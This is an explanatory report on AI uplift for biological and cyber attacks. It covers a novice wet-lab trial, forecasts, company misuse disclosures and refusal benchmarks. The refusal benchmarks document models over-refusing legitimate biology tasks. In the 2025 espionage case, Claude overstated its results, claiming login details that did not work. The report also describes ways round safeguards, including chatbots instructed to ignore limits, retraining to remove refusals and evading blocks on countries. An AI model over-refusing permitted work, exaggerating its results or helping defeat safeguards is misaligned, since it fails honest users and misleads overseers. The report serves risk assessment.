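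Even so, perfect advice on cloning would have had a limited effect on the main outcome. The researchers supplied the DNA for producing the virus, so that task didn't depend on cloning. Only 14 people with models completed it, so better cloning alone could have allowed at most 18% of that group to complete all three core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made and handle badly worded questions much better, so they expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, and handling badly worded questions better particularly helps novices, who often don't know the right terms.

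Replaying real novices' questions is a better guide than an exam written by experts, but it still tests only the model. The person has to believe the answer, ask sensible follow-up questions and do the work. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often scored lower than the model they were using, so people do not always make use of correct advice. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on written questions in their own specialties. Participants had o3 throughout the trial, but not many of them completed the work.

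### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that chatbots can help novices build biological weapons often cite tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down. The virologist Michael Imperiale says in Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that a textbook alone can't teach people why a delicate experiment failed or what to change in the next one.

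The trial supports this view up to a point. Only nine of 153 people completed the core sequence, although they had a working laboratory, all the materials and eight weeks of paid time. Someone acting in secret would have to arrange all of that. The participants also did the tasks separately, so they never had to use what they had made in an earlier one, and some tasks were simpler than in real research. They could have their DNA checked within a day, while an amateur might carry on for weeks without noticing a mistake. Someone who has to complete several steps in a row, with no expert to ask, may fail even if each instruction is correct.

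Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, 2026) that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
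| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these does stop novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only the basic skills, which many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international competition to engineer living organisms. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite a few mistakes.

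The cell culture results are good evidence for this view. Cell culture depends on clean handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which biologists traditionally learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had therefore expected it to be hard, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet succeeded. The recount of the cloning task also supports this view, since two in five of the novices who tried a workable plan carried it out.

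The figures on students are less convincing, because nearly all of them learn from teachers who notice and correct their mistakes. The two sides also disagree about whether the simplest dangerous route requires only routine skills, which the trial did not measure. If it does, a patient novice could acquire them in a few months. If it also requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, most novices will get stuck however good their instructions are. Researchers can't ask novices to attempt the dangerous route, and a test with a harmless virus that is easier to make than most can only suggest an answer.

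If bench skills were easy to learn, chatbots would add little to them, because people could pick them up from videos and practice. But the remaining obstacle would then be knowing what to do, which is what chatbots are best at explaining. People who think the tacit knowledge barrier is low should therefore worry more about errors disappearing from chatbots' advice.

### Novices and trained biologists

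The trial can't show how much the models would have helped someone who already knew how to work in a laboratory. Many people who worry about biological attacks think help for experts matters more than help for novices, because a model with mistakes that would make a novice fail may still save a biologist months. On this view, experts benefit from each new model first, so a company that acts only once novices succeed would be acting after experts had already become more dangerous.

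Past attackers also tended to have some training. People with graduate degrees led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior army researcher. Aum's scientists are the more worrying example for AI because they had money, equipment and laboratory skills but lacked specific knowledge that a chatbot might have supplied.

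The main argument for concentrating on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass-casualty attack if they could, in a country with 300 million people and 200,000 biologists with doctorates. The general public would include 300 such people, and the biologists would include 0.2 on average. A model would add equally to the danger from both groups only if it raised each biologist's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as each novice's.

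That may be a realistic difference. If a novice's chance of getting through every stage is practically zero with or without a model, multiplying it by 300 people has no effect. The calculation also assumes that training has nothing to do with intent and that attackers act alone, but a group or a government can recruit the experts it needs.

People with a biology degree or a few years of laboratory work fall between the novices and the experienced virologists, and may deserve more attention than either group. They far outnumber the virologists, and they already have many of the manual skills whose absence slowed the novices down. The participants in the trial had very little of this experience, and half of them had not studied a biological subject.

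Testing trained people is harder, as Righetti explains. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when the task is to design something new rather than follow an established procedure. Experts also vary greatly, so comparing two small groups is unreliable. One solution is to have each person do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Each expert then serves as their own comparison, so a much smaller trial could detect the same effect. The tasks would have to differ enough that nobody could simply repeat on the second what they had learned on the first.

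### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Core tasks completed with internet only | Core tasks completed with models |
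|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' were the least accurate, mostly because they expected far more novices to succeed without a model than did. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it once was, which would support the view that tacit knowledge matters. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be partly chance.

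The institute also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and 9 raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, which was a sensible response to one imprecise result about novices.

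Respondents also considered a future trial in which 5% of novices completed the core tasks with the internet and 25% did so with models. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Making novices five times as likely to complete the tasks would therefore roughly double the expected risk, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and release the pathogen. If half of the novices with models succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

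Even an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk in a single year amounts to 400 expected deaths if the outbreak kills 100,000 people. The question also included accidental releases, which makes the relative increase look smaller than it would be for attacks alone. If half of the original 0.3% came from laboratory accidents that chatbots do not affect, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would nearly quadruple, from 0.15% to 0.55%. All of these figures are judgements about an event with very little precedent, so they mainly show how much importance informed people would attach to such a result.

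The respondents predicted that if researchers repeated the trial, only 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that newer models had stopped making some of the worst mistakes. Parry and colleagues also note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

A repeat with the same number of people would almost certainly detect a rise from 5% to 25%, but would probably miss one from 6.6% to 11%. Detecting the smaller rise reliably would take about 650 people in each group. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Righetti still thinks researchers should run trials like it about twice a year, and says finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. AI companies released four leading models while his trial was under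 way.

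## What people have been caught doing with chatbots

AI companies can examine what their customers ask, and several now publish accounts of offenders they have found and banned. Real attackers don't take part in trials, so these accounts are some of the best evidence of how they use models. Company records usually show what the model did, but they seldom show whether harm followed, and they can't show how well the offender would have done with a search engine instead.

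### Fraud and translation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers offenders the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. It advertised them as fully human, but about three in four profiles were Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. The studio hired real people for the video calls.

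Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours would produce 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 writers working every day to replace the model. It could have run the same fraud that way, but at a much higher cost. The studio tricked users into paying, and some of them told the characters about serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic doesn't say how much money they lost.

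Refusals did almost nothing to stop this fraud, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app and no single conversation revealed the deception. Some of the work didn't require a very capable model either, since a small model from another company suggested replies for the human staff to send.

Models also let offenders work in languages they don't speak. A China-based operation against Uyghurs in Syria used Claude to draft recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic and translate the replies as they arrived. A human interpreter could have done this, but the operator would have had to find one and trust them.

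### What banned hackers asked for

The best figures on hacking come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies each account's activity according to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| What offenders used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
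|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most offenders wanted help preparing an attack. Few used Claude to find their way around a network they had already broken into, but many may never have got that far, so this doesn't mean Claude was bad at it. Four in five offenders used Claude Code, so agents were already the normal tool for this group.

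Verizon used data from the same project in its 2026 report on data breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, according to theCUBE Research. Fewer than 2.5% of all AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, TechTarget reports, and for the median technique Verizon counted 55 known malicious programs that already used it. Verizon concluded that AI mainly automates and scales up methods that defenders know how to detect, but warned that this might soon change, according to CGTN (2026).

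These figures are good evidence that the offenders' methods already existed, but weaker evidence that the offenders could have used them without a model, because they would still have had to find an old program, adapt it and get it to run. Novices in the biology trials had internet access and still got most of the questions wrong.

Other companies reported similar findings in 2025. Google's threat analysts wrote in January that hackers, including some working for governments, were using Gemini to save time on research, translation and code but were not gaining new abilities. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT's malicious users were adding AI to old methods to work faster. The following month, Google described malware, used by Russian military hackers in Ukraine, that used an open-weight model to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. The commands copied documents and gathered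 basic information about the computer, and a programmer could easily have written them in advance.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share rated medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a sign that AI is making attackers more dangerous. Offenders did shift somewhat from phishing towards work inside networks. But the score depends partly on how much the model contributed and what damage was possible, so anyone who uses Claude inside a victim's network will tend to score higher. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. In Verizon's analysis of 793 offenders, fewer than 1% rated high or critical.

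### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. The attackers connected Claude Code to open-source tools that security testers commonly use. Claude then explored networks, exploited flaws, stole login details and decided what to try next, while people stepped in at a few key moments. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number.

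If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle attack five to ten times as many targets. This is an upper limit, because the remaining work included deciding whom to attack and when to go further, which may be hard to speed up. The estimate also doesn't mean each attack was more likely to succeed.

Outside security researchers were sceptical, mainly because Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let others check the story or search their own systems for the same intruder. The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret, because the model's share of the work would look large if measured by the number of commands, since it can issue thousands, but might be smaller if harder commands counted for more. Anthropic admitted that Claude had exaggerated its results, for example by claiming to have login details that did not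 work.

Anthropic's later descriptions don't settle these doubts because they rely on the same evidence. They also give different impressions of how successful the campaign was. Guru and colleagues write that it compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, while Anthropic's shorter summary, published the same day, describes an attempt to infiltrate targets around the world.

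The attackers could almost certainly have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. They were capable enough to build the system that directed it, and they used 30 catalogued techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Claude did work that people would otherwise have had to do. Some harm followed, but Anthropic did not name the victims, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was. The case is good evidence that a skilled group could hand much of an intrusion to an agent in 2025, but we can learn little from it about what a novice could have done.

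### Intrusions in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar methods among criminals and individuals. All of them used models weaker than Mythos, the company's most capable.

| Offender | What Claude did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian spies | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malicious software whenever security products detected it | Theft of government emails, drone technology and more than 300,000 identity records |
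| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Did nearly all the work in one large theft | Theft of data from about 200 customers of one software company |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock | About 50 organisations targeted and students' personal data stolen |
| One French-speaking activist | Helped exploit a new flaw and build a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and the theft of about 140,000 records that included political opinions |

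Harm clearly followed in these cases, but the amount attributable to Claude varies. Anthropic's attribution of the Russian operation matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group that could hack governments long before it had language models. Microsoft independently described one of the operation's methods in July 2026, so the evidence for this case doesn't come only from Anthropic.

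Of these users, the activist is the most likely to have been helped a lot by a chatbot. Anthropic argues that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. This is plausible, because RAND's agents solved challenges that nearly all its human participants had failed to solve. But Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled the activist already was, and an experienced programmer would have needed much less help than a beginner.

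Anthropic also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, although the activist and the Chinese-speaking group both found flaws that nobody had documented. A new flaw in a product can often be exploited in a familiar way. Verizon's finding about common techniques is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a defender may know the general method well and still have no fix for the particular flaw.

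### Chatbots sold to criminals

Since 2023, sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots that supposedly answer anything. The best known, WormGPT, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was already far behind the best models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name and found that they were ordinary models, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, with added instructions to ignore their usual limits.

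Such a product refuses fewer requests and is more convenient to use, but it is no more capable than the underlying model. That may be enough for phishing emails, but seldom for a long intrusion.

Some sellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

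The more serious offenders in Anthropic's account worked hard to get the best commercial models, despite the refusals. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, all without success. This suggests that serious hackers care more about a model's capability than about whether it ever refuses. However, Anthropic's records cover only people who wanted Claude, so criminals who were satisfied with a permissive open-weight model would not appear in them.

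### Five biological research projects

In the same publication, Anthropic described five cases of biologists using Claude in ways that could support efforts to develop biological weapons. All of the biologists had evaded the company's blocks on users in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

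| Research | What Claude did | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Edited later research documents, and wrote code for the platform that gave the scientists access to models | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the work to two weak models |
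| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with several projects and their progress reports | Largely allowed it |

In the bird flu case, an expert exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5, which were weaker models with fewer safeguards, because Anthropic's safeguards blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic judged that the models' help was limited and mainly clerical, although it counted help with study ideas and design as clerical, and those can matter a great deal in research. The judgement is consistent with what Anthropic knows of these models' abilities, but nobody compared the researcher's progress with and without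 them.

All five projects could probably have gone ahead without Claude. The people involved were working scientists, and at least some had access to suitable laboratories. Writing is also a small part of such work. To use invented numbers, if an application normally takes a month and the research takes three years, a model that writes the application instantly shortens the project by less than 3%. Better advice on which experiments to run could save much more, because one badly chosen experiment can waste months.

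Nobody is known to have been harmed, and the research may have been entirely legitimate. Scientists study how bird flu adapts to mammals partly to recognise a dangerous natural strain early, and venoms are a source of new painkillers. Anthropic was suspicious because of the institutions involved and the users' efforts to hide. The mosquito-borne virus project, for example, officially had civilian researchers but was to take place at a military institute. But hiding is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because any scientist in a country where Claude is blocked has to hide their location to use it.

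When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports Anthropic as saying that the five cases "provide evidence of capability". But Anthropic used that phrase to describe laboratory evaluations of models. It presented the cases as a different type of evidence, about who wants to use the models and for what.

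### The alleged ricin plot in India

In the other recorded case, from November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a doctor who had trained in China, and two other men. They accused him of preparing ricin, a poison from castor beans, for a major attack, according to DT Next's *Gujarat ATS unravels Ricin poison terror plot, arrests 'doctor' and two others*. Police also said his handler was associated with Islamic State's Khorasan branch.

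Accounts of the evidence differ. *Ricin Threat and the Jihadist Conspiracy against India*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, says that police seized nearly 4 kg of castor-bean mash. ORF's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* instead lists four litres of castor oil and three pistols.

The suspects allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about making ricin. The Romanian news site Digi24, citing The Guardian, adds that it is unclear whether the answers helped. It doesn't identify the chatbots or describe their answers, so we can't tell from this case whether a refusal would have made a difference.

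People tried to make ricin long before chatbots existed. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the poison was crude and impure. Saiyed had medical training, so he was not a typical novice. Police stopped the alleged plot before anyone was poisoned, and the accusations do not prove that he could have carried it out. The case shows that people suspected of planning a biological attack may now turn to chatbots, as many people do for other tasks.

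### Why the records can mislead

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for all reasons in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 hacking accounts from a longer list because the records were detailed enough to analyse. The September cases are an even narrower selection, which Anthropic says are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical misuse. These cases can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but not how common it is.

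Companies also catch careless offenders more easily than careful ones. In an invented example, 1,000 careless hackers and 100 careful ones use a chatbot, and its maker catches 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful. The company's records will contain 800 careless hackers and 10 careful ones, so careful hackers make up 9% of the total but about 1% of the records. If careful people are also more skilled, the records will understate the average offender's skill.

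Offenders who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in any company's records. Misuse of permissive, low-capability models is therefore the hardest to observe, and the lack of recorded cases is poor evidence that these models are safe. Even when a company notices misuse, it may see only part of it. Anthropic banned a developer who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

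The companies also have their own interests in what they report. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September cases. Stories of dangerous misuse can make a company's models look powerful and its safety team competent, and can support stricter rules for competitors. They can also put off customers, which gives a company a reason to leave out its worst failures. Anthropic did report several failures, including a case in which it banned a platform's accounts and the operator was back within days.

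Uplift is the hardest thing to learn from the records. In its hacking cases, Anthropic defines uplift as the difference AI made to the harm, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. But there was no second group of spies or activists doing the same work without Claude, so an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate is most convincing for volume and least convincing for skill. With the dating apps, for example, anyone can work out roughly how many people it would have taken to produce the same messages, but a chat log contains only what someone asked for, not what they already knew how to do.

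## How refusals and open weights change what users can reach

The scientist in Anthropic's bird flu case used two of the company's weaker models because safeguards blocked the work on the stronger ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can safeguard it by training it to refuse dangerous requests, screening requests and answers with classifiers, and monitoring accounts for patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation.

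| Safeguard | Cost to an attacker | Cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Time spent on further attempts or on finding another chatbot | Some refused questions, though an explanation may help |
| Classifiers | A second barrier, even when the model itself would have answered | Blocked work, often with no chance to explain |
| Account monitoring | Lost accounts and a risk of exposure | Less privacy and the occasional mistaken ban |

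People who try hard enough can get past all of these safeguards, but the extra time, expense and risk will put some attackers off.

Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot receives a million biology questions and 100 of them come from people who mean harm. A classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the honest ones will stop 95 harmful questions and 9,999 honest ones, or about 105 honest questions for every harmful one. Blocking that many honest questions may be justified to prevent a pandemic, but not to prevent a phishing email.

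Refusals hurt honest users more when an agent does the work, because a single refusal can end the whole job. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of refusal and any refusal ends the job, the agent will finish about 60% of its jobs.

### What classifiers react to

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards on agents doing biological research. The benchmark has 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly all the combinations refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones.

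Most of the refusals came from the companies' classifiers, before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's classifier blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Combinations that refused more of the legitimate tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests the classifiers reacted mainly to wording. For example, one of the legitimate tasks resembled antivenom research and contained the word "toxin".

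These results make classifiers look worse than they are in ordinary use, because Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the legitimate tasks were full of them. Classifiers can stop a careless attacker who asks openly much more easily.

A model that examines the biology might do better than a classifier that reads only the request. When the researchers asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% before. The gain is small, and it was measured on few tasks because the classifiers had blocked so many.

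### Why a refusal rate ranks models badly

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) show in *RefusalBench* that the model that refuses most often is not necessarily the safest. They gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the protein: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a pathogen under the tightest controls. A separate set contained 15 openly harmful requests.

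| Model | Refused, all versions | Refused, harmless protein | Refused, most dangerous protein | Refused, openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% |

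Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but it refused the harmless tasks almost as often as the dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 refused half as often overall and distinguished between them much better. Weidener and colleagues measure this with a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 1 if it separates the two perfectly and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 scored 0.79 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.04.

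However, J depends on a judgement about which requests a model should refuse. Helping with a task about a dangerous protein isn't necessarily careless, because a molecule that binds to a toxin may be a step towards an antidote. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored only 0.13 on the protein tasks, but it scores 0.92, second only to Grok 4.20, if the openly harmful requests count as the dangerous ones instead.

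Simple refusal counts also miss partial help. Gemini partly answered 64% of the tasks about the most dangerous proteins, with caveats or omissions. Such an answer could be a sensible compromise or contain everything an attacker needs, and the count doesn't show which.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of harmless tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused 77%. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards because the older model already refused every task about the most dangerous proteins. Their test could not show whether the newer safeguards were harder to get past, which would be a benefit, but it does show that the newer model is much less useful to people who design proteins for legitimate reasons.

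#### The same models on a different test

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for some of the same models. The team, mostly from SecureBio, wrote 398 prompts that a public chatbot should refuse and 144 that it should answer, and gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones. Opus 4.7 answered 79% of the harmless prompts, although it had refused 77% of the harmless protein tasks.

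The main reason is probably that one test consisted entirely of protein design, while the other covered biology much more broadly. The researchers also reached the models through different services, which may have contributed, especially for Kimi K2.6. A refusal rate therefore depends on the questions and the way the model is reached as much as on the model itself.

It can also change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again in July.

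| Model | Dangerous prompts refused in May | Dangerous prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved because Google began blocking some requests outside the model itself, and it still answered almost all of the harmless prompts. This is good evidence that companies can make a chatbot safer without making it much less useful. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous prompts (96.4%), also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly about subjects close to dangerous ones, so someone studying for a biology exam would rarely be refused.

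*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) examined how a provider's refusals affect developers who build products on its model. On one set of legitimate biology questions, the provider refused 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. Developers can't reverse these refusals with anything they add afterwards, and the refusals can make developers' own safeguards look better than they are. Two of the combinations Mahato tested seemed to separate risky questions from harmless ones well, but the provider's refusals accounted for 55.3 percentage points of the difference. The added safeguards contributed nothing in one combination and made the result 4.3 points worse in the other.

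### One permissive model is enough

The most permissive model in Marshall and colleagues' test, which was open-weight, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Using six permissive models together raised the total only to 388. Only ten prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models.

If a strict chatbot refuses a request, the user can therefore nearly always get an answer from another one. But Marshall and colleagues counted a response as an answer if it contained the kind of information requested, even if that information was incorrect, so the permissive model may have been wrong in many of the 379 cases.

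Refusals by the best models withhold only the help that users couldn't get from the best permissive alternative. That is a lot of help if the alternative is much weaker. If it is nearly as good, refusals mostly inconvenience honest users and lead attackers to switch models.

The same reasoning helps explain why Anthropic puts its strictest safeguards on its most capable models. The bird flu researcher ended up using Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused 41.1% of the dangerous prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 28.1%. Weak safeguards on these two models are defensible as long as the models give limited help and equally capable alternatives are easy to get.

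### What changes when weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) describes the moment the weights become downloadable as the critical boundary. Before then, the company can update its classifiers, watch for misuse, close accounts or shut the model down. Afterwards, it can't do any of this for copies people run themselves. Publishing the weights also has benefits, since it lets outsiders study and adapt the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

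| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The company can strengthen them at any time | The user can remove them |
| Classifiers | The company runs them on every request | The user decides whether to run any |
| Account monitoring | The company can investigate and ban users | There are no accounts to monitor |
| Recall | The company can withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw existing copies |

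Removing trained refusals from an open-weight model takes some skill, but once one person has done it, they can publish the altered model for everyone else to use. People have already done this with many models.

A refusal rate is therefore an even weaker guide to what users can get from an open-weight model than from a hosted one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts in Marshall and colleagues' test, the highest rate of any open-weight model. That figure applies only to the model as OpenAI released it, and an altered copy might refuse fewer prompts or none.

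### How far open-weight models lag behind

Since anyone can make an open-weight model permissive, the danger depends on how capable these models are. Older estimates, which Zhang still cites, put them between six months and a year behind the best closed models. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is about four months. AISI found that two leading open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

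AISI's estimate of how fast time horizons grow makes it possible to translate the lag into ability. If the best models' horizon doubles every d months, then a model that is L months behind has a horizon that is a fraction

F = 2^(−L/d)

of the best. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind has a horizon 55% as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind has one 36% as long. Such a model is clearly worse than the best, but still strong enough for many attacks.

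The models that solved all of RAND's hacking challenges came out in February 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would reach the same level between June and September. A permissive model that looks weak beside the newest commercial one may therefore match the best models from a few months earlier.

An average lag can't predict when open-weight models will gain a particular ability. On some tasks there may be no lag. Zhang cites reports from developers that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 set records for searching and browsing when it came out in January 2026. But open-weight developers may take longer to match an unusual jump like Mythos Preview's, and any of them could stop publishing their best models.

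### OpenAI's worst-case test

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it considered whether an attacker could train the model further until it reached the company's "High" capability threshold in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also considered whether the release would substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

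In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained one version of an open-weight model to stop refusing and to answer biology questions using a web browser, and another version on 264 hacking challenges.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
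| With gpt-oss as released | Large gains on some tests, mostly from removing refusals and from browsing | Little or no gain |
| With OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the rest | No better on any test |
| With other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not tested |

Refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. On four other tests, from SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

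OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing the weights might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them significantly. OpenAI then published the weights.

The 2025 laboratory trial gives this judgement some support, at least for novices, because participants did not clearly benefit from o3 and the other models available to them.

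#### How far to trust the comparison

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. Retraining its rivals would probably have made them look more dangerous too, narrowing the gap between them and gpt-oss. This strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little, but it also means the study underestimated how dangerous open-weight models already were.

The researchers may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. They had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, and anyone who downloads the model can keep improving it for years. However, few attackers could match OpenAI's expertise. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although SecureBio's involvement provided some outside evidence.

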